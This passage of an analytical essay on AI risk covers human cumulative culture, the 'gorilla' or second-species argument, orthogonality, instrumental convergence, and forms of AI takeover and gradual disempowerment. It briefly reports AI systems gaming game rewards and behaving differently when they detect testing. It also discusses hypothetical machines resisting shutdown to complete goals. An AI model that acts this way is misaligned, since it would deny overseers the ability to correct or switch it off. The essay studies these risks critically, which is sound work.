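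*Through Time and Across Traits*, a review of theories of human evolution, lists several explanations besides Pinker's and Boyd's, including the benefits of long-distance running and of outmanoeuvring rivals within the group. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, emphasise that hunter-gatherers live in camps that include many non-relatives and often exchange members, so ideas travel between camps.

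### Apes and children on the same tests

Young children should beat apes at every kind of mental task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly at social tasks if humans are specialised for learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks, lasting three to five hours in all, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what another person could see or was trying to do.

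| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to work out where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

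Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children got about twice as many social tasks right. This counts against the idea that humans are ahead by the same amount at everything. However, much of the social gap comes from learning by demonstration, which had only three trials. Without it, the children would average about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees about 49 per cent, which narrows the gap from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better on three of the four physical tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctive human ability may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case, which Pinker could readily accept.

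The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that the experimenters were human, which would put apes at a disadvantage in tasks that depend on a relationship with the experimenter. The children also had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions. Herrmann's team replied that the parents and instructions should have helped the children just as much on the physical tasks, where they had no overall lead. They added that the children were shyer with the experimenters than the apes were, and that the one study to compare human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. Because only one study made that comparison, the size of the social gap remains uncertain. Tomasello (2018), a co-author of the experiment, acknowledges that researchers have also moderated the older view that children imitate a demonstrator's actions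 while chimpanzees copy only the result.

The children were two and a half, which limits what the experiment can show about adults. By 20, humans are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning too. This may be because they have spent years learning from others, as Herrmann and colleagues believe, or because their brains kept growing after two and a half. A test at a single age cannot distinguish between these explanations.

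### The size of the human brain

Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes, but elephants and whales have even larger brains. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2013) compared brains by their number of nerve cells, or neurons. Her laboratory had developed a method of dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because the neurons themselves are bigger, while a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about ten or eleven times as large.

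An average human brain has 86 billion neurons, as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. A rodent brain as heavy as a human one would have about 12 billion. Herculano-Houzel estimates 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. In the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does much of the thinking, humans have 16 billion neurons, gorillas and orangutans 9 billion, and chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that its abilities may come simply from having so many neurons.

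If an ordinary primate brain became human mainly by getting about three times as many neurons, then a moderate increase in the same ingredients can have enormous results, which partly supports the argument about machines. But the increase was not enough by itself. Herculano-Houzel estimates that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier human species, had 76 to 90 billion neurons, which is within the modern human range. Neither species spread beyond Africa and the temperate parts of Eurasia, while modern humans had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. The comparison is rough, since the estimates come from skull volume and brains of equal size may work differently.

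Brains and culture probably helped each other grow. A human brain uses about 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of the body's energy, and Herculano-Houzel suggests that people could get that much energy only because they had learned to cook. Children learn to cook from adults. Boyd and colleagues likewise argue that once there was useful knowledge to absorb, natural selection favoured brains that could absorb more of it.

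### Stranded explorers and lost tools

A direct way to separate the effects of intelligence from those of inherited knowledge is to look at intelligent people who lack the knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to look for the Northwest Passage, with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island. All 129 men died, mostly from starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He asked the local Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and he and his crew survived. Explorers in other places have failed to find water or make fire where foragers had done both for centuries, according to *Cultural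 evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter.

The contrast between Franklin and Amundsen is striking, but it is not a controlled experiment. Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food. The Inuit of the area lived in small groups because the land and ice supported few people, so Franklin's 129 men might have gone hungry even with Inuit skills, whereas Amundsen had a crew of six. Recognizing that the Inuit were worth learning from also took a kind of intelligence. Still, Franklin's men had the same brains as the Inuit, and in about two years they did not work out how to hunt seals as the Inuit did.

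Some societies have lost useful tools. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland killed many of the older people, who knew how to make things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, although the streams were full of fish. They remembered that these things existed but could not make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 with all three, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. This case is better evidence than the Franklin expedition, because the Polar Inuit were at home in the Arctic and clearly wanted the tools.

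The case of Tasmania is more famous and more disputed. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia at the end of the last ice age, and archaeologists found that its people later stopped making some kinds of tool. Joseph Henrich explained the loss in 2004 with a model in which everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and do better, and they become the models for the next generation. The more learners there are, the better the luckiest is likely to be. The average change in skill per generation is:

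change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

- N is the number of learners, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- α (alpha) is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is larger for skills that are hard to learn.
- β (beta) is how much the copies vary.

For example, if α is seven times β, skill improves only with more than about 616 learners. With 2,000 learners it rises by about 1.2β per generation, and with 200 it falls by about 1.1β. In this model, a small, isolated population can lose difficult skills even though its members are as intelligent as anyone else.

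Critics doubt that this happened in Tasmania. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) summarises a review by Krist Vaesen and three other archaeologists and philosophers, who found that the Tasmanian record does not fit such models. The Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but went on to make stone tools, clothes and canoes, which are more complex. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes replaced the models' usual measure of complexity with one from the economist Herbert Simon and found that population size mattered much less.

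Comparisons of living societies give mixed results on whether larger populations have more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* examined 40 small farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tool they had, and 39 per cent of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. Studies of hunter-gatherers have not found the same pattern. In a paper plane experiment described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, designs flew further over successive generations when each person had one earlier plane to copy, but not when people had two or four. The extra planes may have overloaded their memory. People who worked alone improved about as much as those with one plane to copy, but one person can master paper planes in an afternoon,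 which is not true of more complex technology such as kayaks.

The critics dispute the claim that population size drives gains and losses of technology. Even if they are right, people still inherit far more than they could invent. The Greenland case does not depend on Henrich's model either.

Neither intelligence nor inherited knowledge is enough alone. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not become members of human society, so inherited knowledge is of little use without a mind that can absorb it. Franklin's men had such minds but lacked the knowledge. Most definitions of intelligence, including the one used here, also include learning, which covers learning from other people. The claim that intelligence explains humans' position is therefore reasonable if intelligence includes that ability and many people have had a long time to use it. The claim is probably false if it refers only to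 how well one person can solve problems alone.

### What machines would inherit

Katja Grace, a researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, compares two people in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics, and can send money or messages to almost anyone. His advantages come largely from other people's intelligence. Grace concludes that one should expect a machine exactly as intelligent as a human to achieve "nearly nothing" without access to what society has built up.

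Real AI systems are much closer to Bob's position than to Alice's. Developers train them on a large share of what people have written, so they start with more recorded knowledge than any person could read in a lifetime. Grace's best guess is that they will be better than humans at extracting knowledge from this stock and at coordinating with one another. If so, the cultural explanation would make machines look more formidable, because they would be strong in what made humans successful.

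Machines can also pass on skills in a way that people cannot. A retiring surgeon's students must each train for years, and some will never be as good, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model exactly and run as many copies as its computers allow. In Henrich's formula, exact copying makes α zero, so a skill need never decay as kayak-making did in Greenland. But it also makes β zero, so nothing improves. A population of identical machines doing identical things would be like the copiers who failed to notice that the herds had moved. To improve, the machines would have to try different approaches and share whatever worked, which they could do quickly. They would also be less likely than the people folding paper planes to lose track when following four designs at once.

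Some human knowledge is not in any text. The owner of a factory can use the knowledge its designers built into it without being able to write that knowledge down. Apprentices learn how hard to scrape a hide, or what safe ice looks like, by watching others. A machine could follow a Fijian food taboo without knowing the reason for it, as people do, but only if someone had recorded the taboo. Grace thinks AI systems could also pick up such knowledge if people gave them the same opportunities to watch and take part. Until then, they probably miss less in programming than in boatbuilding.

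Machines may also lack social standing. Bob can use what society offers because he can hold a job, own property, sign a contract and vote, and people listen to him. Grace points out that humans may choose not to give AI systems these rights, and that wages for a machine's work would normally go to its owner. A machine could then add a great deal to shared knowledge but gain little power itself, although its owner might gain a lot.

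The cultural explanation also affects how capable a machine would have to be to match human achievements. Grace argues that a person twice as clever as anyone else would not have technology twice as good, because each individual adds so little to what everyone shares. The project to build the first atomic bomb employed about a hundred thousand people for several years, and adding John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, did not remove the need for their work. On this reasoning, a machine or collection of machines should be expected to match a whole society's achievements only if it can do a society's worth of work. Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence, outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts, is much closer to that standard than a comparison with one clever person. Copying machines makes the standard easier to reach, since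 a hundred thousand copies of a machine as capable as a good engineer might be able to do what no single engineer could.

### Human self-regard

People may care about being the most intelligent beings on Earth even if it makes no practical difference to them. In 1950 Turing listed this feeling among the objections to thinking machines as the "heads in the sand" objection, which he phrased as "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", followed by the hope that machines could not think. He thought consolation was more appropriate than refutation, since wishing that something were false is no evidence against it.

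The claim that intelligence sets humans apart can mean that reason is essential to humans or that only humans have it. A reasoning machine would show that humans are not the only ones who reason. It would not show that reason is inessential to being human, just as discovering another warm-blooded animal would not show that mammals can do without warm blood. But Aristotle chose reason because plants and animals lacked it, and someone who accepted his method might now look for something that machines lack as well.

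The AI proofs of 2026 give mathematicians particular reason to ask whether Turing was right that intellectuals would mind machine intelligence most. A mathematician who wanted to know the answer has gained from a machine's proof, which is as valid as a person's, but one who wanted to be the person who found it has lost the chance to, even if the machine never does anything else.

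## The argument from human dominance

The argument from human dominance is an inference from humans' control over other animals to machines' likely control over humans. Whether any gorillas are alive in a hundred years, for example, depends mostly on what people do with forests. In its simplest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control the fate of other species. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it.
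2. Humans have this control because of their greater cognitive ability.
3. Machines will exceed humans in that ability.
4. Therefore machines, rather than humans, will control the future.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) gives a similar list, but adds to the conclusion the claim that the future "will lose most of its value". That claim needs its own argument, since a future controlled by machines could be good or bad for people. The premise about cognitive ability is reasonable only if that ability includes learning from others, because humans depend heavily on cumulative culture. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow.

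### How the versions differ

Russell uses the comparison to pose a problem that he thinks people can solve. As quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he writes that the gorillas' ancestors created the human lineage, "accidentally, to be sure", and that gorillas now have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow". The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable" and proposes that researchers stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives.

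In *AGI safety from first principles*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) calls his version the second species argument. He observes that humans control the world through complex societies and advanced technology. If AI systems become better at the tasks that keep people in control, and do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo divides the argument into four claims: people will build machines much more intelligent than themselves, the machines will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with what people want, and the machines will gain control of humanity's future. He is most confident in the first claim and least confident that the machines will have large-scale goals. He concludes that people have a significant chance of losing control unless they make a concerted effort to prevent it.

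Bostrom's version is about stopping a machine that has already become dangerous. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, he asks why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never "flicked the off switch to humanity", and answers that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent machine would be much better at this. Russell agrees that people could not rely on switching such a machine off, any more than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

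Yudkowsky and Soares state the most extreme conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Citing the book in support, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a country's nuclear weapons may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Rendall et al. consider loss of control a serious danger of an AI race between the United States and China, but not "a foregone conclusion".

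Many people who warn about superintelligence do not rely on the gap in intelligence alone. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 analysis of opinions about AI risk, found that 12 speakers argued that very capable machines would destroy humanity because their goals would leave no place for humans. Only four argued directly from the gap in intelligence to a loss of control.

### Elephants, moths and mice

The argument cannot be about just any cognitive ability, because calculators are skilled at arithmetic but control nothing. The technology writer Kevin Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet people control chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow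 it. Ngo's wording deals with both calculators and chimpanzees, because it refers only to the tasks people use to maintain control.

A harder problem is that greater intelligence rarely brings control among other animals. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to dominate them in any sense. Carlsmith likewise notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Only humans have wide control over other species. If intelligence brought control by itself, there would also be a hierarchy below humans, with apes near the top and insects near the bottom, and there is no sign of one.

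Intelligence may not even help a species survive. Klotz (2026) notes in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid wiped out about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and could shelter underground or in water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Klotz also cites a 2016 study that found mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction today, because they have fewer young and take longer to raise them.

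Klotz's evidence is about how long species last, and he accepts that humans are ecologically dominant. Horseshoe crabs may well outlast humans, but they cannot stop humans from building on the beaches where they lay their eggs. He also argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species using it, such as nuclear war. If so, intelligence may harm the species that has it, but it still has large effects on the world.

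One reply to the cases of the elephants and the mice is that intelligence brings control only above a threshold. A slightly cleverer ape finds more fruit but lives much as its ancestors did. A species that can invent tools, pass them on and plan against a particular opponent can keep gaining advantages until no other animal can resist it. Elephants and chimpanzees are below this threshold, which would explain why they don't control moths and mice. Klotz considers a similar reply about extinction, that no earlier species was intelligent enough to foresee and deflect an asteroid. He calls the point fair but speculative, because it is untested.

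The threshold explains human dominance over other animals but weakens the comparison with machines. Gorillas are below the threshold, whereas humans and very capable machines would both be above it. Humans' control over gorillas is therefore no evidence about what happens between two kinds of agent that can both invent, plan and pass on knowledge. The Neanderthals in Bostrom's talk are a closer parallel, but they had about as many neurons as modern humans, so their disappearance does not clearly show that the more intelligent side wins. Since only one surviving species has crossed the threshold, nobody can tell from the history of life whether there is a higher one.

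A gorilla cannot understand a rifle, make one, or negotiate with the person holding it. Machines would have crossed a comparable threshold between machines and humans if they regularly produced working technology that human experts could not understand even after a patient explanation. Another sign would be people losing contests of strategy to machines even with help from every machine they still controlled. It would also matter whether machines could run power stations, mines and chip factories without people, because until then people could resist by refusing to work. High scores on tests of mathematics or programming would not show any of this. People can often check a proof or use a program they could never have written, which leaves them much better placed than gorillas.

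Machines might not need a second threshold if every further increase in intelligence brought more power. That is a separate claim, and the history of other species offers little evidence for it.

### People design machines

Gorillas did not steer human evolution, but people choose what a machine learns from, what behaviour to reward and which other systems it can use. Carlsmith considers this difference a more important weakness in the analogy than the case of the mice. Gorillas might be in a much better position today if they had selectively bred early humans to be gentle towards them.

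How much this difference helps depends on how well designers can control what they make. People have bred dogs and cattle to suit human purposes, but these animals can't plan or communicate as people do, so they are poor evidence that designers could shape something more intelligent than themselves. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways AI designers can fail. They may specify an objective badly and get what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Or they may reward the right behaviour without knowing why the machine produces it. For example, a shop assistant who only wants a promotion may be as polite as one who likes customers, but may stop being polite once promoted.

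Milder versions of these failures already happen. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes video-game programs that collect points by exploiting a flaw in the game, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. According to Rendall and colleagues, leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. This makes it harder for designers to find failures before release.

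Competition could also put some of the design beyond anyone's control. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that evolutionary pressures will act on AI systems and may favour selfish behaviour. Each company might design its own products carefully, but if customers and governments kept choosing whichever system gave them the greatest advantage, nobody would control the overall process. People would still have far more influence over their successors than gorillas had over humans. The analogy with gorillas cannot show whether that influence would be enough, because that depends on engineering and politics.

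### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that arguments for catastrophe use "intelligence" in two different senses. They analyse an argument that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

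Müller and Cannon argue that escaping human control takes general intelligence, the kind humans have, but that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals that someone else has set. A chess program with purely instrumental intelligence considers nothing beyond the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But a machine that can think this broadly should also be able to consider whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

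Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary, vastly improved AlphaGo. Those who fear such a machine suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to be sure of winning, but not that it would conclude that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why the machine should have the first kind of thought and never the second.

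Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. Changing goals would normally lead to fewer, so it decides not to change. It would agree to protect ecosystems if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it switched and offered it 10^17 paperclips if it did, but it would still be deciding by the number of paperclips.

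Häggström adds that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. An intelligent person can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese and conclude that it is not. Likewise, a Go machine could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, and conclude that doing so would not affect the only thing it values, the number of games it wins.

This reply works for a machine with one fixed final goal, but Häggström acknowledges that assuming such a goal is somewhat circular. If there were objective moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, the paperclip machine would not keep its goal. He doubts that there are such truths, but does not rule them out. Häggström also suggests that humans change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. AI systems that learn from human writing might be similarly confused, in which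 case the single-minded paperclip machine would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

The disagreement matters more for harm than for control. Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with general superintelligence would be out of human control. They dispute that a machine capable of escaping control would be unable to question a destructive goal. They also warn that highly capable machines with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used them badly.

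### Whether machines would want power

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind most current AI, argues that intelligence and the wish to dominate are unrelated. He points out that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves live in hierarchies and compete for rank, while orangutans are clever but show no such drive. Politicians often employ people cleverer than themselves, and most of those employees do not try to take their place. LeCun expects designers to make machines like these employees. In a passage Russell quotes, Pinker likewise argues that people who fear a takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

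Russell answers that a machine would not need any such drive. A machine told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it does not care about its own survival. The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and influence over people. A charity that wants to cure malaria and a stamp collector have different goals, but more money would help both. The claim that many different final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same useful things is called *instrumental convergence*.

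A machine would not need to feel aggressive to harm people either. The writer Michael Shermer had argued that it would need something like aggression, and *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a reply that a heat-seeking missile has no emotions but still steers towards its target. Humans have also harmed gorillas without wishing to rule them. Loggers who clear a forest usually want timber, but the gorillas still lose their home.

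Instrumental convergence explains why power would be useful to a machine, but not how much of it the machine would seek. Bales (2025), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, contrasts narrowly scoped goals with broadly scoped ones. A system that has to give advice about a single share within the next minute has no use for a power station, whereas one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, can always use more resources. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

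Trying to gain power can also be risky. An employee who tries to overthrow the boss may lose a good job, and a machine that tried to seize a laboratory might provoke people into shutting it down. The machine would have to weigh that risk against the possible gain. LeCun is right that intelligence does not supply ambition, and Ngo agrees that humans succeeded because of a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as their intelligence. But ambition can come from an open-ended task as well as from instinct, so leaving out the instinct would not be enough to make a machine safe.

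### From control to harm or benefit

Losing control can make people better off. Airline passengers leave the flying to a pilot, and would be in danger if they insisted on taking turns. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could similarly be very good if the AI shared people's aims, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. On this view, refusing to hand over control to such an AI could be a serious mistake.

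More intelligent machines might have better values. Dung sets out the case for this, though he ultimately rejects the idea that they must. More intelligent people tend to be better at reasoning and learning in general, which should include reasoning and learning about morality. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. The philosopher Peter Railton has also suggested that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a machine could not easily become very good at one while remaining very bad at the other.

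Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A skilled con artist may know exactly why people value honesty. Similarly, a superintelligence could write excellent papers on ethics while wanting only to make paperclips, and those papers would give it no reason to want anything else.

Some philosophers hold that this separation is impossible. According to *moral internalism*, anyone who sincerely judges that an action is morally required is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. If both views are true and a superintelligence could discover the moral truths, it might seem bound to act well.

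Dung argues that internalism offers no such guarantee, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the machine would still have killed everyone. Dung's argument shows that a superintelligence could have bad goals, though not that it probably would. He leaves open whether learning to solve a wide range of real-world problems would rule out some goals.

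Agents with different goals do not always fight. Between species, mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference are all more common than one species trying to exterminate another. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among them, although the wolves could easily eat the monkeys' young. Zoologists think the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People could wipe out a great many bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Swimmers usually avoid jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton.

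These examples show that conflict is not inevitable, but their number is weak evidence of how likely it is. People have a reason to protect bees as long as nothing else pollinates crops as cheaply. Many of the species that people ignore live in places with little that people want, such as the deep sea. If machines needed electricity, land and metals, which people also use, their indifference could be as harmful as hostility. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric scheme. They add that people and machines might each fear that the other would strike first, and so end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

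### Takeover and disempowerment

Machines could also gain much power without people losing any. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes *power-to*, the ability to do things, from *power-over*, the ability to make others do things. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains power-to by becoming rich, and patients gain it by becoming healthy. Power-over can also be harmless, as when a basketball coach decides how a team will train, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Instrumental convergence gives machines a reason to seek power-to, but showing that people would lose out takes a further argument. Bales considers three ways they might.

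| Form of disempowerment | What happens to people | What would make it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Machines exercise illegitimate power over them | Force works better for machines than trade |
| Incapacitation | They can no longer build good lives for themselves | Machines seek resources without limit |
| Disenfranchisement | They lose their influence over the direction of civilisation | Machines have long-term, large-scale goals |

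People could suffer one of these without the others. If machines left Earth to humans and built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, people might live well and govern themselves but have no say in most of what happened.

Machines may dominate people only if their abilities fall within a certain range. Machines that were too weak could not control people, while sufficiently strong ones might not need human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Bales calls the range between these extremes the Goldilocks zone, and it is unclear whether any machine would be in it. Even a machine in this range might do better by hiring people than by forcing them to work. Countries often trade with neighbours they could invade, because war is expensive and uncertain. People could also retaliate with the help of other AI systems, especially if several were competing for power.

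Machines far above the Goldilocks zone could still harm people by taking what they need. Bales quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI might neither love nor hate a person, "but you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". This would require a machine with nearly unlimited goals and the ability to seize nearly everything. Bales concludes that if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, the case that machines would disempower humans is relatively strong, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled.

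People could also lose control without a takeover, even if no machine outwitted anyone or wanted to rule. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this could happen slowly, in a process they call *gradual disempowerment*. As *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* explains, the economy, the state and culture now depend on people taking part. If machines increasingly took people's place, institutions would have less need to serve human interests. A government that raised its taxes from automated companies, for example, might worry less about keeping its citizens employed and content.

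### A more defensible version

The objections leave a narrower argument standing:

1. Humans control other species by means of certain abilities, including planning, inventing technology, cooperating in large numbers and building on earlier knowledge.
2. Suppose that machines together come to far exceed people in these abilities, even when people use every tool that remains under their control.
3. Suppose also that some of these machines pursue large, lasting goals that people did not intend and cannot correct.
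4. Then, where those goals conflict with what people want, the machines will probably get their way.

Elephants and calculators are no longer counterexamples, because neither has those abilities. People's role as designers affects whether they could correct the machines' goals, and LeCun doubts that the machines would have such goals at all. The conclusion covers only cases of conflict, so it does not establish how common conflict would be or whether people would be worse off.

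The argument still depends on machines not cancelling out one another's advantages. If competing companies and countries each had powerful systems, people might be able to use some of them against others, as Bales suggests. The argument also depends on machines either not needing human workers or being able to pay, persuade or force them to help.

Neither condition is necessary for large consequences, since obedient machines could also transform the world. But obedient or not, machines could do this only if their extra intelligence gave them substantially more power than people already have, and the comparison with gorillas cannot show that it would.

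## How much power greater intelligence gives

A person can be much cleverer than a head of government and still have far less power, because power also comes from money, allies, numbers and official position. How much machines could change the world therefore depends partly on how far intelligence can make up for lacking the others. Machines would start with few of them, since they have no votes and usually no property, and their owners can switch them off.

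Grace distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to increase their share over time, as a family that owns most of the land in a town can use the rent to buy the rest. The second is that the more intelligent side will increase its share even if it starts with much less. People would have the advantage if the first claim were true, because they currently control nearly everything, whereas the second would give machines the advantage. Grace knows of no theoretical reason to believe either claim, so the case for the second has to rest on evidence.

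### Ability and success among people

People who score higher on intelligence tests earn more, but not overwhelmingly more. According to figures Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace adds that elected representatives seem only slightly cleverer than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

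Sweden has unusually good data on intelligence and leadership, because for decades it tested nearly all young men for military service. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the results of more than a million men with records of who later ran a company. The median chief executive of a large company scored in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, about the same as doctors, but hardly any of the men who scored that high ran a large company. Chief executives stood out more on a combination of cognitive ability, height and traits such as emotional stability, which psychologists judged in an interview. The median was in the top 5 per cent on that combination.

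Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), found that Swedish politicians also scored higher on intelligence tests, on average, than the people they represented, even after allowing for family background. Intelligence helps people reach powerful positions, but it is one of several advantages that do.

However, measuring the effects of intelligence by pay and office may understate them. A chemist who invents a better fertiliser may enable millions of people to eat more while earning an ordinary salary and gaining no power. Grace suspects that people become rich and famous more often by displaying cleverness, as comedians and novelists do, than by using it to make decisions, as engineers do. She argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it should pay at least as well as displaying it. She allows that the difference may only reflect which professions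 give most of the rewards to a few stars.

### Whether people are too alike to tell

A common reply is that people differ too little in intelligence for such studies to reveal its full effect. If every adult were between 170 and 171 centimetres tall, a study of basketball players would find that height hardly mattered, but a player three metres tall would still be very hard to beat.

Grace answers that human performance often varies a great deal, and uses chess as an example. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players:

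expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's lead in rating points, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who leads by 400 points should score about 91 per cent. Grace estimates that the best and worst human players are 2,000 points apart, a gap at which the weaker player should score about one point in 100,000 games. Grace roughly estimates the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random at 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range is wide even on a scale that starts from random play. Machines took about four decades to cross much of that range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world chess champion in 1997.

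This shows that people differ substantially at chess, but chess ratings depend on years of practice as well as general ability. A grandmaster may be no better than a club player at learning to run a restaurant. The spread of ratings is therefore weaker evidence that people differ widely in general intelligence. And no study of people can include anyone far outside the human range, however wide it is. The Swedish results are therefore a reasonable guide to a machine slightly cleverer than a chief executive, but a poor one to a machine that outperforms whole organisations.

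### Chess with missing pieces

Chess games played at odds can also measure how much skill makes up for a lack of resources. In these games, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. A knight is worth roughly three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. If a chess program starts without a knight and still wins half its games against a certain player, its extra skill is worth about a knight against that player.

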